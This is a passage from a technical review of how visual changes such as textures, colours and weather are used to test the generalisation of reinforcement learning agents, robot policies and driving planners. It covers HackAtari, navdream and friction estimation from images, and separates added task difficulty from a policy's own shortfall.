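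Failure at zero exposure is also harder to interpret. An agent that has met one rare tree can learn that hitting it yields wood, but an agent trained only on the first appearance has no such experience, and its training may never show that colour is irrelevant to what an object does. If the new appearance does not reveal whether a creature is a cow or a zombie, no agent could know whether to eat it or fight it before trying. Stanić and colleagues call this failure expected, because success would require fast adaptation. An agent with memory could in principle experiment and remember the result, but the two LSTM agents had the largest losses, at 4.9 and 5.1 points. Some of the drop may therefore come from a lack of information rather than from visual fragility.

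The paper is also inconsistent about which objects change. The environment description and the caption to the variant pictures list trees, cows, zombies, stone, coal and skeletons. The results section lists iron instead of coal, then later gives iron as an example of something that does not change. Coal is probably correct, since both the description and the caption list it. The difference matters because an agent at zero exposure can still rely on anything that keeps its old look, and the best tools in the game require iron.

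Factor World shows a similar benefit from variety. The largest gap in success rate for any factor was about 0.4 with 5 training environments, and every gap was below 0.1 with 100. The number of demonstrations for each task stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety, not extra data. KAGE-Bench also reports smaller gaps with more varied training backgrounds.

The variety can come from tasks other than the one being tested. Only 35.2% of the real robot's demonstrations came from the same setting as the test, and the rest showed other activities, such as opening a fridge. When Xie and colleagues left out the rest, performance barely changed on the original scenes but was clearly worse under most of the visual changes. Before calling a texture new, a tester should therefore check the whole training set, including data from other tasks.

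### Changing one factor or several at once

Changing one factor at a time makes a gap easier to attribute, but a new room usually has new walls, lighting and furniture together. Whether single tests predict the combined loss depends on how the factors interact. Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of their seven factors with the measure

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the success rates under each change alone and P_AB is the rate under both. A value of zero means that the pair is exactly as hard as the harder change alone. For 16 of the 21 pairs, the value was between −6% and 6%. Two pairs, object texture with distractors and lighting with distractors, were easier than the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can study the factors separately.

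Results on the real robot were similar. The success rate was 52.8% (19 of 36 trials) with a new table texture, 50.0% (18 of 36) when new distractors were added to it, and 55.6% (20 of 36) when a new background was added instead. Each combination therefore differed from the texture change alone by only one trial. If the table texture and the distractors caused failures independently, the success rate with both would be about 46% (0.528 × 0.806 / 0.917). The observed 50% is about halfway between that and the 52.8% expected if the distractors added no failures, and 36 trials are far too few to tell which is right.

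LIBERO-Plus reports a different result. Fei and colleagues measured success rates of 85.75% with new backgrounds, 57.30% with new camera positions and 37.70% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, the success rate with both would have been about 49%. On the measure from Factor World, the background and camera pair scores −34%, and the other four pairs that include a background change score between −18% and −29%. Of all 15 pairs of factors, 12 departed from independence at the 5% significance level, but background with lighting did not.

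The training mix may explain some of this disagreement, since the Factor World policies learned from several environments with different looks, while standard LIBERO demonstrations contain little visual variety. The policies and the ranges of change also differ. The Factor World result is not a general rule, so a tester who needs to know about combined changes has to test them. Seven factors that can each be old or new give 128 combinations, so most benchmarks test only a few.

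EBench tests new backgrounds, reworded instructions and new objects separately, then all together. Across four vision-language-action models, success was between 29% and 42% with new backgrounds or reworded instructions, between 21% and 41% with new objects, and between 19% and 38% with everything changed. Every model did worst in the combined condition. But the "background" condition replaces both the textures and the lighting, so its results don't show which of the two lowered success. The new objects also differ in shape as well as appearance, so the combined condition changes how the robot has to grasp.

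## Checking that the changed task can still be solved

A new texture can make a task harder even if the physics and rewards stay the same, because the policy relies only on the image. For example, the texture can hide objects against the background. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks on a black background. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests on all 25 combinations of five player colours and five brick colours, including black. If the paddle and ball are as black as the background, the only clue to the ball's path is which bricks disappear, so a low score would not show that the policy is fragile.

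A texture can also hide a cue. The grain of a wooden block may be the only thing that shows which way round it lies, and plain paint covers it. A texture can also make two objects look alike. If a robot must fetch the salt, and someone paints the salt and sugar jars the same white and shuffles them, no policy can succeed more than half the time.

People looking at the game in colour may not notice the problem, because Atari agents usually get small greyscale images. The brightness formula used earlier for the purple background gives 76 for both pure red (255, 0, 0) and a mid-green (0, 130, 0), so the agent can't see a red ball on that green, although a person easily can.

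### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song (2019) proposed in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that, for any test of generalisation, a single policy should exist that is optimal in all the training, validation and test environments.

In reinforcement learning, two environments can call for different actions after the same observation, and then no policy is best in both. Researchers who work on image classification take for granted that one function can be best on both the original and the changed images. Each photograph has one correct label, which brightening the photograph does not change, so a function that returns the correct labels has the lowest possible error on every photograph, and therefore on average.

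Random seeds satisfy the principle. Suppose a simulated robot starts each episode in a random pose and everything after that is deterministic. We can treat each seed as a separate environment, then train on some and test on others. The policy that is optimal for the original environment, with its random starts, is also optimal for each seed. Irpan and Song put CoinRun's random textures in the same class, because a new texture does not change which action is best.

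Hidden changes to gravity or friction break it. In many simulated robot tasks, the policy observes only the position and speed of each joint, which do not reveal the friction at a single moment. Say a robot must slide a box with one push, and the right force is 1 on a slippery floor and 3 on a rough one. The penalty is the square of the error. If the floors are equally common, a policy that always pushes with force a has an average penalty of

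½(a − 1)² + ½(a − 3)²,

which is smallest at a = 2, where it equals 1. The best single policy is therefore wrong on both floors, while a policy that knew the floor would have no penalty at all.

This also undermines the comparison between training and test. If the training set contains three slippery floors and one rough one, the best force in training is 1.5, with an average penalty of 0.75. Over the full range of floors, that force has a penalty of 1.25, which is worse than the penalty for a = 2. Training has found the best policy for its data, but not the one the tester wanted. Irpan and Song argue that such a benchmark is closer to a test of memorisation. When the principle holds, at least one policy is best in both training and test, and the remaining problem is to find a training method that reaches it. Other policies may still match it in training but fail on new textures, as in the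 linear example with the weights α and 1 − α.

One remedy is to give the policy the information it needs to predict the best action. A designer can include the friction in the observation, or give the policy a memory so it can push gently once and learn from the result.

The principle that one policy should be optimal in both versions is necessary for textures, but it does not settle whether the variant is harder. A policy that works from images can respond differently to purple and black backgrounds, so it can be optimal in both versions even if purple hides half the cliffs. To be optimal on purple, it only has to fall off as rarely as the image allows. To find out how much harder the texture makes the task, a tester needs the best attainable score in each version.

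### Splitting the drop into difficulty and shortfall

The best attainable score, written J*, is the highest average score that any policy could reach with the same observations and the same memory. If J is the score of the policy under test, its drop splits into two parts:

J(original) − J(variant) = [ J*(original) − J*(variant) ] + [ shortfall(variant) − shortfall(original) ],

where the shortfall in each version is J* − J. The first bracket is the difficulty that the texture adds. The second is the extra distance by which the policy misses the best score.

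Suppose a texture change lowers a policy's success rate from 0.90 to 0.50 and the best attainable rate from 0.95 to 0.60. Of the policy's 0.40 drop, 0.35 is due to the task becoming harder, since even the best possible policy would lose that much. Only the remaining 0.05 is due to the policy, whose gap below the best attainable rate grows from 0.05 to 0.10. A tester who looked only at the policy's success rates would call it fragile, although added difficulty accounts for seven-eighths of the drop.

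If the best attainable rate on the variant were 0.85 instead, the same two success rates would mean 0.10 of added difficulty and 0.30 of added shortfall. The conclusion depends heavily on J*(variant), which an ordinary texture test does not measure.

### Ways to estimate the best attainable score

The most direct check is to train a new agent on the variant. It receives the same images as the policy under test, so it is also affected if the change makes objects harder to see, and any score it reaches is attainable. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to altered Atari games, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. One of the games is Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a ten-lane road and earns a point per crossing. An agent trained on the normal game scored 31.4 on it and 24.6 when all the cars were black. An agent trained with black cars scored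 32.7. If the two trained agents are a fair guide to the best attainable scores, black cars made the game no harder, and the first agent's 6.8-point drop was due entirely to its policy.

Retraining can also underestimate the score that is achievable on the changed task. The same experiment included Donkey Kong without its barrels and Kangaroo without its enemies. The retrained agents scored 0 on both, while human players averaged 50,000 (the cap in the study) on Donkey Kong and 12,200 on Kangaroo. The agents never encountered a reward during training, so they had nothing to learn from. A low score after retraining may therefore mean that the training failed, even though the task is easy.

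A specialist retrained on one variant may set too high a standard for a policy that has to cope with many. Suppose a door has a red button and a blue button, placed left and right at random. In one variant the red button opens the door, and in the other the blue one does, so the variants differ only in the colours of the buttons. A specialist for either variant succeeds every time. But the two variants produce the same pictures, so a single policy without memory can average no better than 50% across them. A change of colour alone therefore breaks unchanged optimality. A fairer comparison would be one agent trained on both variants with the same memory as the policy under test. Even that agent has practised with the new colours, whereas a policy that encounters them for the first time may have had no way to learn what they mean, as in CrafterOODapp's zero-exposure condition.

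Human players are useful for this check because they need little or no training on the variant. If they do well, the picture must contain enough information for a person to play well. But people see the full picture in colour, react more slowly than a program, and may be poor at the game to begin with.

Some testers use an agent that receives the latent state directly. This is a good check on the physics, because a change in the agent's score means the edit has altered more than the image. However, the agent cannot detect camouflage because it doesn't receive the image, so it would score the same with a black ball on a black background as on a white one. At best, its score gives an upper limit on what an agent could achieve from images. If a retrained agent scores 0.60 and a nearly optimal agent with the latent state scores 0.97, the best attainable score from images lies somewhere between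 the two. The retrained agent may have scored lower because the texture hid something or because the retraining went badly.

### How HackAtari makes its variants

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so Delfosse and colleagues change the games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells hold the speeds. Finding the right cell takes some care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but only cell 21 controls the paddle. A change to cell 50 has no effect, and the game overwrites it at the next step.

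Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended HackAtari to more than 224 variants of over 33 games. They took agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames and tested them, without further training, on 32 variants of 17 games. Six kinds of agent (DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, i-DQN and MDQN) worked from pixels, while others received object positions instead. Every kind of agent did significantly worse on the variants overall.

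To check that the variants were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with 15 games and one variant of each. Their final data cover 128 people, who each played one game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes with their scores recorded, then played the variant for another 15. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for good scores.

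Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

Blüml and colleagues calculate these relative changes by subtracting a random player's score from each score, then dividing the change by the original score above random. This allows for variants in which points become easier to get, such as the Asterix variant, where random play scores 2,063 instead of 219. It corrects for a change in the worst reasonable score but not in the best attainable one, which the comparison with human players is meant to address.

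Several features of the study may make people look more adaptable than they are. The original game always came first, so everyone had about half an hour of practice before meeting the variant. In the smaller 2024 study, which used the same order, players (at least three per game) averaged 21.7 on normal Freeway and 29.3 with black cars. Black cars seem unlikely to make the game easier, so practice, or chance with so few players, is the more likely explanation. Players in the larger study may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all cars are stopped. Finally, Blüml and colleagues chose variants on which most agents had done badly and on which they expected people to do well, so the results show that such variants exist but are little evidence of how common they are.

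### Colour changes and gameplay changes

Most of the 15 variants alter the game itself, for example by removing Seaquest's enemies, stopping Freeway's cars or holding Frostbite's ice floes still. Only two change colour alone, giving Boxing a red boxer and Breakout a red paddle and ball. The wider test of agents includes three more. The table gives scores on the original game, then on the variant. Agent scores are interquartile means, the average of the middle half of the results. The "masks" agent is a PPO agent that receives images marking only where the objects are.

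| Colour change | PPO | IMPALA | Masks | People | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 | 96 / 96 | −2.8 / −0.9 | 1.5 / 1.1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 / 4 | 303 / 76 | 259 / 256 | 8.4 / 10.3 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 / 413 | 303 / 247 | 259 / 278 | not in study | 1.3 / 0.9 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 31 / 25 | 33 / 28 | 33 / 33 | not in study | 0 / 0 |
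| River Raid: new colours | 16,186 / 368 | 17,421 / 721 | 7,958 / 7,850 | not in study | 1,534 / 1,476 |

The masks agent's performance barely changes, which is good evidence that the memory edits left the gameplay intact. This result cannot show that the recoloured objects are still visible, because the masks agent, like an agent given the latent state, does not see their colours.

In Boxing, people scored about as badly as random play on both versions, so their stable scores do not show that a score of 99 is still possible with a red boxer. The PPO agents received greyscale images in which the boxer they controlled had always been white and the opponent black. Pure red has a greyscale brightness of 76 out of 255, much closer to black than to white. The agents may therefore have had trouble telling which boxer was theirs, a problem that people playing in colour would not have had. Retraining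 an agent with the red boxer would show whether a score of 99 is still possible.

The human evidence is better for Breakout. People scored well above random play when the paddle and ball were red, so they could see the ball. IMPALA scored 76 on the same variant, several times the human average, so at least that score is possible from the image. PPO scored 4. Most of the gap between 4 and 76 must be due to PPO, while the gap between 76 and 391 might be due to PPO, the difficulty of the variant, or both.

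River Raid has the largest drop and the least evidence to explain it. PPO scored 368 in the new colours, well below random play, so its actions must have been harmful. Either the policy had learned to steer by particular shades, or the new colours made the jet's surroundings hard to tell apart in greyscale. The study has no results from human players or a retrained agent on this variant, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from a harder task and how much from a shortfall in the policy.

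Some gameplay variants show more clearly what agents learn, although they are not texture tests. In Kangaroo, the aim is to climb to the mother kangaroo's joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earned 4.5 times as much. Removing the monkeys took away the reward that agents had learned to collect. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while human scores rose from 460 to 2,431. PPO's drop probably had nothing to do with how it processed the images.

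Editing the memory also limits which variants are possible. In Kangaroo, for example, the positions of the ladders are not stored in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting the games from scratch, so that users can replace the images of characters directly. PPO agents again performed worse on most variants, and changing the images without changing the gameplay was enough to make them fail in several of the 15 games. The paper warns that some modifications change the difficulty or the optimal policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous, and recommends reporting changes to the visuals, dynamics and reward separately.

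### The Pong agent that follows its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by the HackAtari researchers found that trained agents position their own paddle based on the computer's paddle. This works very well in the normal game.

The "lazy enemy" variant breaks the link between the opponent's movement and the ball's. When the ball is travelling towards the agent, the program keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into memory, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball. The ball behaves normally and stays in full view. PPO's average score, its points minus the opponent's, fell from 18 to −15. IMPALA's fell only from 9 to 6, so agents don't inevitably depend on the opponent's movement.

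The human scores are weaker evidence that the variant can still be solved than their 55% relative improvement suggests. People improved from −15.2 to −12.2, but they were still losing badly and were only slightly ahead of PPO. The retrained agent is much better evidence. In the 2024 experiment, PPO dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 on the variant, while an agent trained on the variant reached 18.1. The best attainable score had not fallen, so PPO's whole 28.6-point drop was a shortfall from what was still attainable.

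### Do people succeed only because of what they already know?

One objection to human controls is that people start with knowledge that the agents lack. An adult playing Boxing knows that a boxer in different colours is still a boxer. The agents had trained on a single game, in which their boxer was always white.

The objection is sound, but it applies to only one of the two conclusions a tester might draw. Good human scores on a variant show that the picture contains enough information for a player with the right assumptions, but not that an agent could have learned those assumptions from its training. Blüml and colleagues write that drops on their variants "reveal flawed reasoning rather than increased task difficulty". That fits Pong, where the ball was visible throughout training and an agent that tracked it would have passed both tests, but it is harder to defend for a boxer whose colour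 never varied during training.

Even so, a policy that fails when its boxer changes colour does depend on that colour, and it will fail in use whether or not its training could have taught it to ignore colour. The objection matters more for how to fix the policy than for whether it has a fault. If the training data could not have taught the policy to ignore colour, developers need to vary the colours or build in some prior knowledge. Blüml and colleagues argue for the second option, giving agents more of the assumptions that people bring to a game.

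The objection is also weaker for vision-language-action models, because their web pretraining probably included mugs in many colours. Such a model may still not have learned that a mug's colour does not affect how to pick it up.

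## When appearance and dynamics change together

The tests described so far change how an environment looks but not its physics. In practice, appearance and physics often change together. If a robot fails on a floor that is both whiter and more slippery than the old one, its success rate alone does not show which difference caused the failure.

### Build errors, real correlations and knock-on effects

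Sometimes the builder of a variant changes the physics by mistake. A simulator may store an object's texture in the same file as its mass, friction and collision shape, the simplified outline used to compute contacts. Swapping the whole file to get a striped mug may therefore also make the mug lighter or its handle narrower. A detailed texture can also change the timing, because it takes longer to draw, and in a simulator that runs in real time the policy then receives each image later. Some benchmarks change physical properties on purpose, such as LIBERO-PRO, whose altered objects differ in size as well as colour and texture. Accidental changes can also happen with real objects. When Xie and colleagues covered a cabinet top with patterned paper, the can stood on that paper, which may have gripped it slightly better or worse than the bare surface.

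In other cases, appearance and dynamics change together because they do so in the world. Snow turns a road white, and snow and ice also reduce pavement friction, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program* site. A faithful simulation of winter has to change both, which confounds any test of how a policy handles the change in color alone.

A purely visual change can also produce what looks like a change in the physics. Suppose the stripes make the robot reach 2 cm too far to the left, so that it bumps the mug towards the edge of the table. The mug was never in that position in the demonstrations, and the robot fails to recover. The mug slides a different distance and ends up in a different place than in the original episode because the robot took a different action. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) are the same, so the performance gap still measures an effect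 of appearance and needs no correction.

Part of that failure comes from the unfamiliar position, though. To find out how much, a tester can restore the plain red look just after the bump and let the policy continue. If the policy still fails even with the familiar look, more varied starting positions in training may help as much as more varied textures.

### The two-by-two design

To separate the effects of appearance and dynamics, a tester needs all four combinations of old and new. Suppose a walking robot has these success rates:

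| | Original dynamics | New dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Original appearance | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| New appearance | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Making both changes lowers success from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. If we change the appearance first, success falls to 0.80, so appearance accounts for 0.10 of the drop and the dynamics for the remaining 0.50. If we change the dynamics first, success falls to 0.70, so the dynamics account for 0.20 and appearance for 0.40. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new appearance lowers success more on the slippery floor than on the familiar one.

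The difference between 0.40 and 0.10 is the interaction, the 0.30 of the drop that occurs only when appearance and dynamics both change. A robot might produce such numbers if it detects slips by watching the floor move past its camera. It catches most slips on a familiar pattern and rarely slips on a grippy floor, so either change alone does little harm. We could average over the two orders in which the changes can be made, which gives 0.25 for appearance and 0.35 for dynamics. These figures add up to 0.60, but the new appearance doesn't cause a drop of 0.25 on either floor.

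A tester who runs only the original and the combined variant sees success drop from 0.90 to 0.30 but can't tell how much each change contributed. The new appearance would explain the whole drop if success were 0.30 with the new appearance alone and 0.90 with the new dynamics alone, and none of it if those two figures were reversed.

The design needs more episodes than a simple comparison. With 100 independent episodes in each cell, the 0.10 gap has a standard error of 0.05, while the interaction has a standard error of about 0.08 because it combines the errors of all four cells. An interaction of 0.30 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.10 would not.

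Some simulators already separate appearance from dynamics. In the driving simulator CARLA, rain and puddles affect only the camera image, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios. A CARLA puddle therefore looks wet but has no effect on grip. CARLA's own documentation has tutorials on adding patches of different friction and on changing a vehicle's physics while it drives. A tester could use these to run all four combinations of wet or dry appearance and high or low friction.

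### Replaying the same actions

Before running a policy, a builder can check that a change meant to be purely visual has not altered the physics. The builder records the actions from an episode in the original version, then replays them in both versions from the same starting state and with the same random seed. The builder compares the latent states and rewards at each step and checks that both episodes end at the same step. Because the actions are fixed, the policy's reaction to the new look cannot cause a difference, so if the latent states diverge, something other than the image has changed.

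This check can reveal errors that a success rate would miss. Suppose a recorded action pushes the mug at 0.5 m/s and lets go. A sliding object stops after v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its initial speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.7 the mug slides 1.8 cm, and with μ = 0.5 it slides 2.5 cm. The replay would show this 7 mm difference even if the robot lifts the mug equally often in both versions.

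States can also differ slightly between replays when nothing has changed, because some simulators are not deterministic and contacts between objects can quickly magnify a rounding error. The builder should therefore first replay the actions twice in the original version to measure this difference. If the simulator is random by design and has no fixed seed, the builder has to compare the spread of outcomes over many replays in each version.

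A replay tests only the events that occur in it. If the gripper never touches the mug, the mug could weigh twice as much without changing the log. The recordings should therefore include grasps, slides and collisions. They should also include some actions the policy took in the variant, since these may lead to places it never reaches in the original.

Other checks are cheaper or catch different errors:

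- Compare the two configuration files line by line for mass, friction, size, collision shape, length of time step and delay between image and action.
- Render a depth image of both versions, in which each pixel shows distance instead of colour. If the depth images differ, the visible geometry has changed.
- Run the latent-state agent described earlier. Its score should stay the same, apart from chance.
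- Weigh real objects, and tilt the surface until they slide. The tangent of that angle is the friction coefficient, so an object with μ = 0.7 slides at about 35 degrees and one with μ = 0.2 at about 11 degrees.

None of these checks can detect camouflage.

### New levels and new worlds

Some well-known tests of generalisation change the scene along with the image. Procgen is a collection of 16 video games, including CoinRun, that generate a new level from each seed. Stanić and colleagues describe it as a test of generalisation through procedural level generation, and it works well for that purpose. But each new level changes the starting state as well as the scenery, so a performance gap between training levels and new levels does not isolate the effect of texture. To measure that effect, a tester would have to draw the same level twice with different graphics.

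In CrafterOODnum, the companion to the CrafterOODapp test of new colours, Stanić and colleagues changed how many trees, coal deposits, cows, zombies and skeletons the world of Crafter contains. The easiest world has 764 trees and 3 zombies, compared with 189 and 15 in the default, and the hardest has 52 trees and 60 zombies. Each world looks different to the agent, but the hardest also gives it less to eat and more to fight. Stanić and colleagues note that every achievement remains possible, although rewards are sparser when there are fewer objects.

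The table shows Crafter scores in the training world, then in the test world, for a standard agent and for one of the object-centric agents.

| Trained in | Tested in | PPO-CNN | OC-SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Default | 13.1 / 8.8 | 18.6 / 12.8 |
| Default | Easiest | 10.3 / 11.3 | 11.5 / 12.9 |
| Easiest | Hardest | 14.6 / 3.0 | 17.8 / 4.9 |

Agents trained in the default world scored higher in the easiest one because the test was easier, not because their vision had improved. Their performance gap is therefore negative.

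The scores of agents trained in the default world also help to split the drops in the first row. PPO-CNN scores about 10.3 when trained in the default world. If the trained agents are a fair guide to the best attainable scores, 2.8 points of its 4.3-point drop come from the harder world and 1.5 from what it failed to carry over. OC-SA lost more, 5.8 points, when it moved from the easiest world to the default, but its score of 12.8 is still better than the 11.1 to 11.5 it reaches after training in the default world. The easiest world was apparently the better place to learn, so OC-SA's drop is not evidence of a failure to generalise. Stanić and colleagues trained no agents in the hardest world, so the same comparison can't be made there.

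### Rain and snow in navdream

Driving researchers face the same confound when they test a planner on recordings from rainy days, because those recordings usually come from different streets. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it in *The Constant Eye*. Their benchmark, navdream, uses an image-generating model called Flux to redraw 2,304 recorded driving scenes in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, sunrise, sunset, dappled light, a vintage photo, a toy-like video game, motion blur and digital noise. With three camera views per scene, this makes 69,120 images.

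The scenes come from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on real recordings that excludes most trivial driving. A planner receives the images and the car's current motion and returns a path for the next four seconds, which the car then follows in a simple simulation. The planner gets no new images during those four seconds, so a small steering error cannot lead it to an unfamiliar view. The scores therefore leave out any further mistakes the first error would cause, and errors that would build up on a road may look harmless.

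Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of planner. LTF outputs a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a noisy path in several steps, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. Each came in three versions. The first had ordinary training, and the second also trained on five of the generated styles. The third used DINOv3, an image network trained on a vast number of internet pictures, and kept it frozen, so training on driving data did not change it. The table gives scores out of 100 on the original images, then on the five styles that no planner had trained on.

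| Planner | Ordinary training | Five other styles added | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 / 76.0 | 85.2 / 81.9 | 85.7 / 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 / 80.4 | 86.6 / 82.0 | 87.3 / 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 / 82.9 | 87.9 / 85.2 | 87.8 / 87.2 |

The planners lost between 5.0 and 8.5 points with ordinary training, but less than one point with a frozen DINOv3. Both the choice of network and freezing it seem to matter. In a separate comparison with a smaller DINOv3, LTF's score fell from 86.4 to 84.5 when the network was frozen, and from 86.4 to 79.9 when it was fine-tuned on driving data.

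These comparisons are fair only if the redrawn scenes keep their geometry. Wang and colleagues call the change in geometry "negligible" but report no measurement of it. A generated image could shift a kerb or remove a distant cyclist, and the scoring would still use the original positions. Even if the road stays in place, it may be harder to follow, since the heavy-snow prompt includes "ground covered with snow", which would hide lane markings. The builder of such a test could check for these changes by running the same lane and object detectors on both images and reporting how well the detections overlap for each style.

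The DINOv3 planners scored within a point of their original results, which would be unlikely if the new images had misplaced many kerbs. This is indirect evidence that enough of the geometry survived. Relying on the car's current motion alone would not have produced these scores, since holding speed and direction scores only 22% on scenes selected in this way, on an earlier version of the score. So most of the other planners' drop probably comes from the planners themselves rather than from distorted images. But the results are averaged over five styles, and the average could mask one style with badly distorted roads. Wang and colleagues do not name the styles, so it is unclear whether they included rain or snow.

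### What a planner loses by slowing down

Wang and colleagues keep the original expert trajectory, the path that a human drove in the original weather, for all ten styles. For sunset or a vintage photo, this is clearly right. Rain and snow are different, because a sensible driver would not have driven the same way. The prompt for heavy rain even asks for "slippery ground". On city roads with traffic lights, speeds fall by 10 to 25% on wet pavement and by 30 to 40% on snow or slush, according to FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*

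The reason is braking distance, which follows the same formula as the sliding mug. Excluding the driver's reaction time, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs at least 16 m to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.7, as on a dry road, and 57 m if it is 0.2. If a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead when the brakes engage, the car on the dry road stops with 24 m to spare, while the car on the slippery road reaches the pedestrian at about 8 m/s. To stop within 16 m on the slippery road, the car would have to be travelling at no more than 8 m/s when it starts braking.

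Suppose a planner in a navdream snow scene slows from 15 m/s to 8 m/s as quickly as a real road with friction 0.2 would allow. This takes 3.6 seconds, and the car covers about 44 m in the four-second scene instead of 60 m. Navdream uses the score from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules by a weighted average of other qualities. Progress has 5/16 of the weight in that average, and is measured as the distance covered divided by the distance a rule-based reference planner could safely cover. If the reference planner covers the full 60 m, the cautious planner's progress is 0.74, and it loses 0.26 × 5/16 of the score, or about 8 points out of 100.

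In this benchmark, a policy gains little by driving cautiously on snow and does best to ignore it. The simulation moves the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which computes motion from speed and steering angle and has no tyre friction, so a car on generated snow brakes and turns as well as on a dry road. Slowing down can still help if another car is close ahead, but never because the road is slippery.

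The expert trajectory plays only a small part in this. It does not set the target speed, and the score uses it mainly to waive a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule. The loss comes from the progress term and the missing friction, so replacing the expert's path with one from a snowy day would not be enough to fix the problem.

Caution can explain very little of the points lost by LTF and DiffusionDrive with ordinary training. Their progress scores fell by only 1.5 points, while their scores for staying on the drivable surface fell by 4.9 and 4.4. These planners steered off the road, which is dangerous in any weather. GTRS-Dense is harder to judge. Its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, which, given the scoring weights, would explain roughly a third of its 5-point drop in overall score. In one published example it planned to stay almost still, which could be a sensible response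 to a road it could not detect clearly or a breakdown in its scoring of paths.

The DINOv3 planners made as much progress in the new styles as in the original images. Wang and colleagues present this stability as robustness, which is correct for a change of lighting. If heavy snow was among the styles, however, the same result would mean that the planners kept their usual speed when they should have slowed down.

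### Reading friction and force from images

Policies can benefit from the link between a surface's appearance and its physics. Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation*, built RS-Net, a network that estimates friction from a colour photograph of the ground. A four-legged robot's controller then uses the estimate to limit how hard each foot pushes sideways. A foot slips if the sideways force exceeds the friction coefficient times the vertical force, so a foot carrying 60 N can push sideways with up to 30 N at a coefficient of 0.5 but only 6 N at 0.1.

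In 1,000 simulated trials, Prajapati and colleagues sampled the ground from six materials (asphalt, brick, grass, ice, sand and tile) and set its texture and friction to match. A controller that always assumed a friction of 0.5 stayed upright in 79% of trials, while the same controller stayed upright in 100% when it used RS-Net's friction estimates. On ice, the controller with the fixed value fell within three seconds.

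No trial in this experiment put an ice texture on a grippy floor or an asphalt texture on a slippery one. An ordinary texture-variant test would create such mismatches, because it changes the texture and keeps friction fixed. The controller with the fixed value ignores the image, so its performance gap would be zero and it would look perfectly robust. The controller with RS-Net might well slip on ice that looked like asphalt. The test would therefore favour the fixed-value controller, even though it fell in a fifth of the realistic trials.

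Prajapati and colleagues also had a real robot walk from a rubber mat onto a whiteboard covered in cooking oil. The robot stayed upright with RS-Net but slipped with a fixed friction value. But a whiteboard looks very different from rubber even without oil, so the network may have responded to the smooth white surface rather than the oil. A dry whiteboard would be a useful control.

Friction estimates from images can be quite wrong. *Seeing Through the Feet* (Alvankarian, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision-language model's estimates from photographs with published measurements. The model estimated 0.45 for pebbles (measured 0.43), 0.55 for rocks (measured 0.48) and 0.76 for concrete (measured 0.54). Its estimates for concrete varied by only about 0.01 over ten attempts, so consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. The model did rank the three surfaces correctly, which may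 be enough to choose between two routes.

Some physical facts do not appear in the image, such as a hole covered by grass. Alvankarian and colleagues therefore trained a second network to assess the ground from the motion of the robot's body and the effort in its joints. It learned from the vision-language model's labels but works without a camera, so it can respond to a pothole under grass once the robot has stepped into it. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (2025) likewise estimates friction from a robot's body measurements. A robot with such a sense can rely less on colour, but it has to touch the surface first, which is too late for a car that needs 57 m to stop.

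Grip strength raises the same issue in manipulation. For *ForceBand*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people's muscle activity with a wristband as they handled objects, and converted it into finger forces. A robot policy trained on these forces and on video then had to pick up, squeeze and put down nine objects, including a 43 g packet of chips and a 650 g mustard bottle. Its peak force ranged from 3.2 N to 19.3 N depending on the object. It squeezed correctly in 72 of 80 trials, while a policy that could only open or close the gripper never did. The wristband also estimated force with less than half the error of methods that used video alone. He and colleagues conclude that vision provides useful cues about contact but cannot reliably show how strong a hidden force is.

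The robot policy receives its current grip force as well as the image, but before contact it must rely almost entirely on the image to identify the object. If a tester repainted the mustard bottle to look like a packet of chips, a weak first grip would be a reasonable mistake.

### When ignoring appearance is a fault

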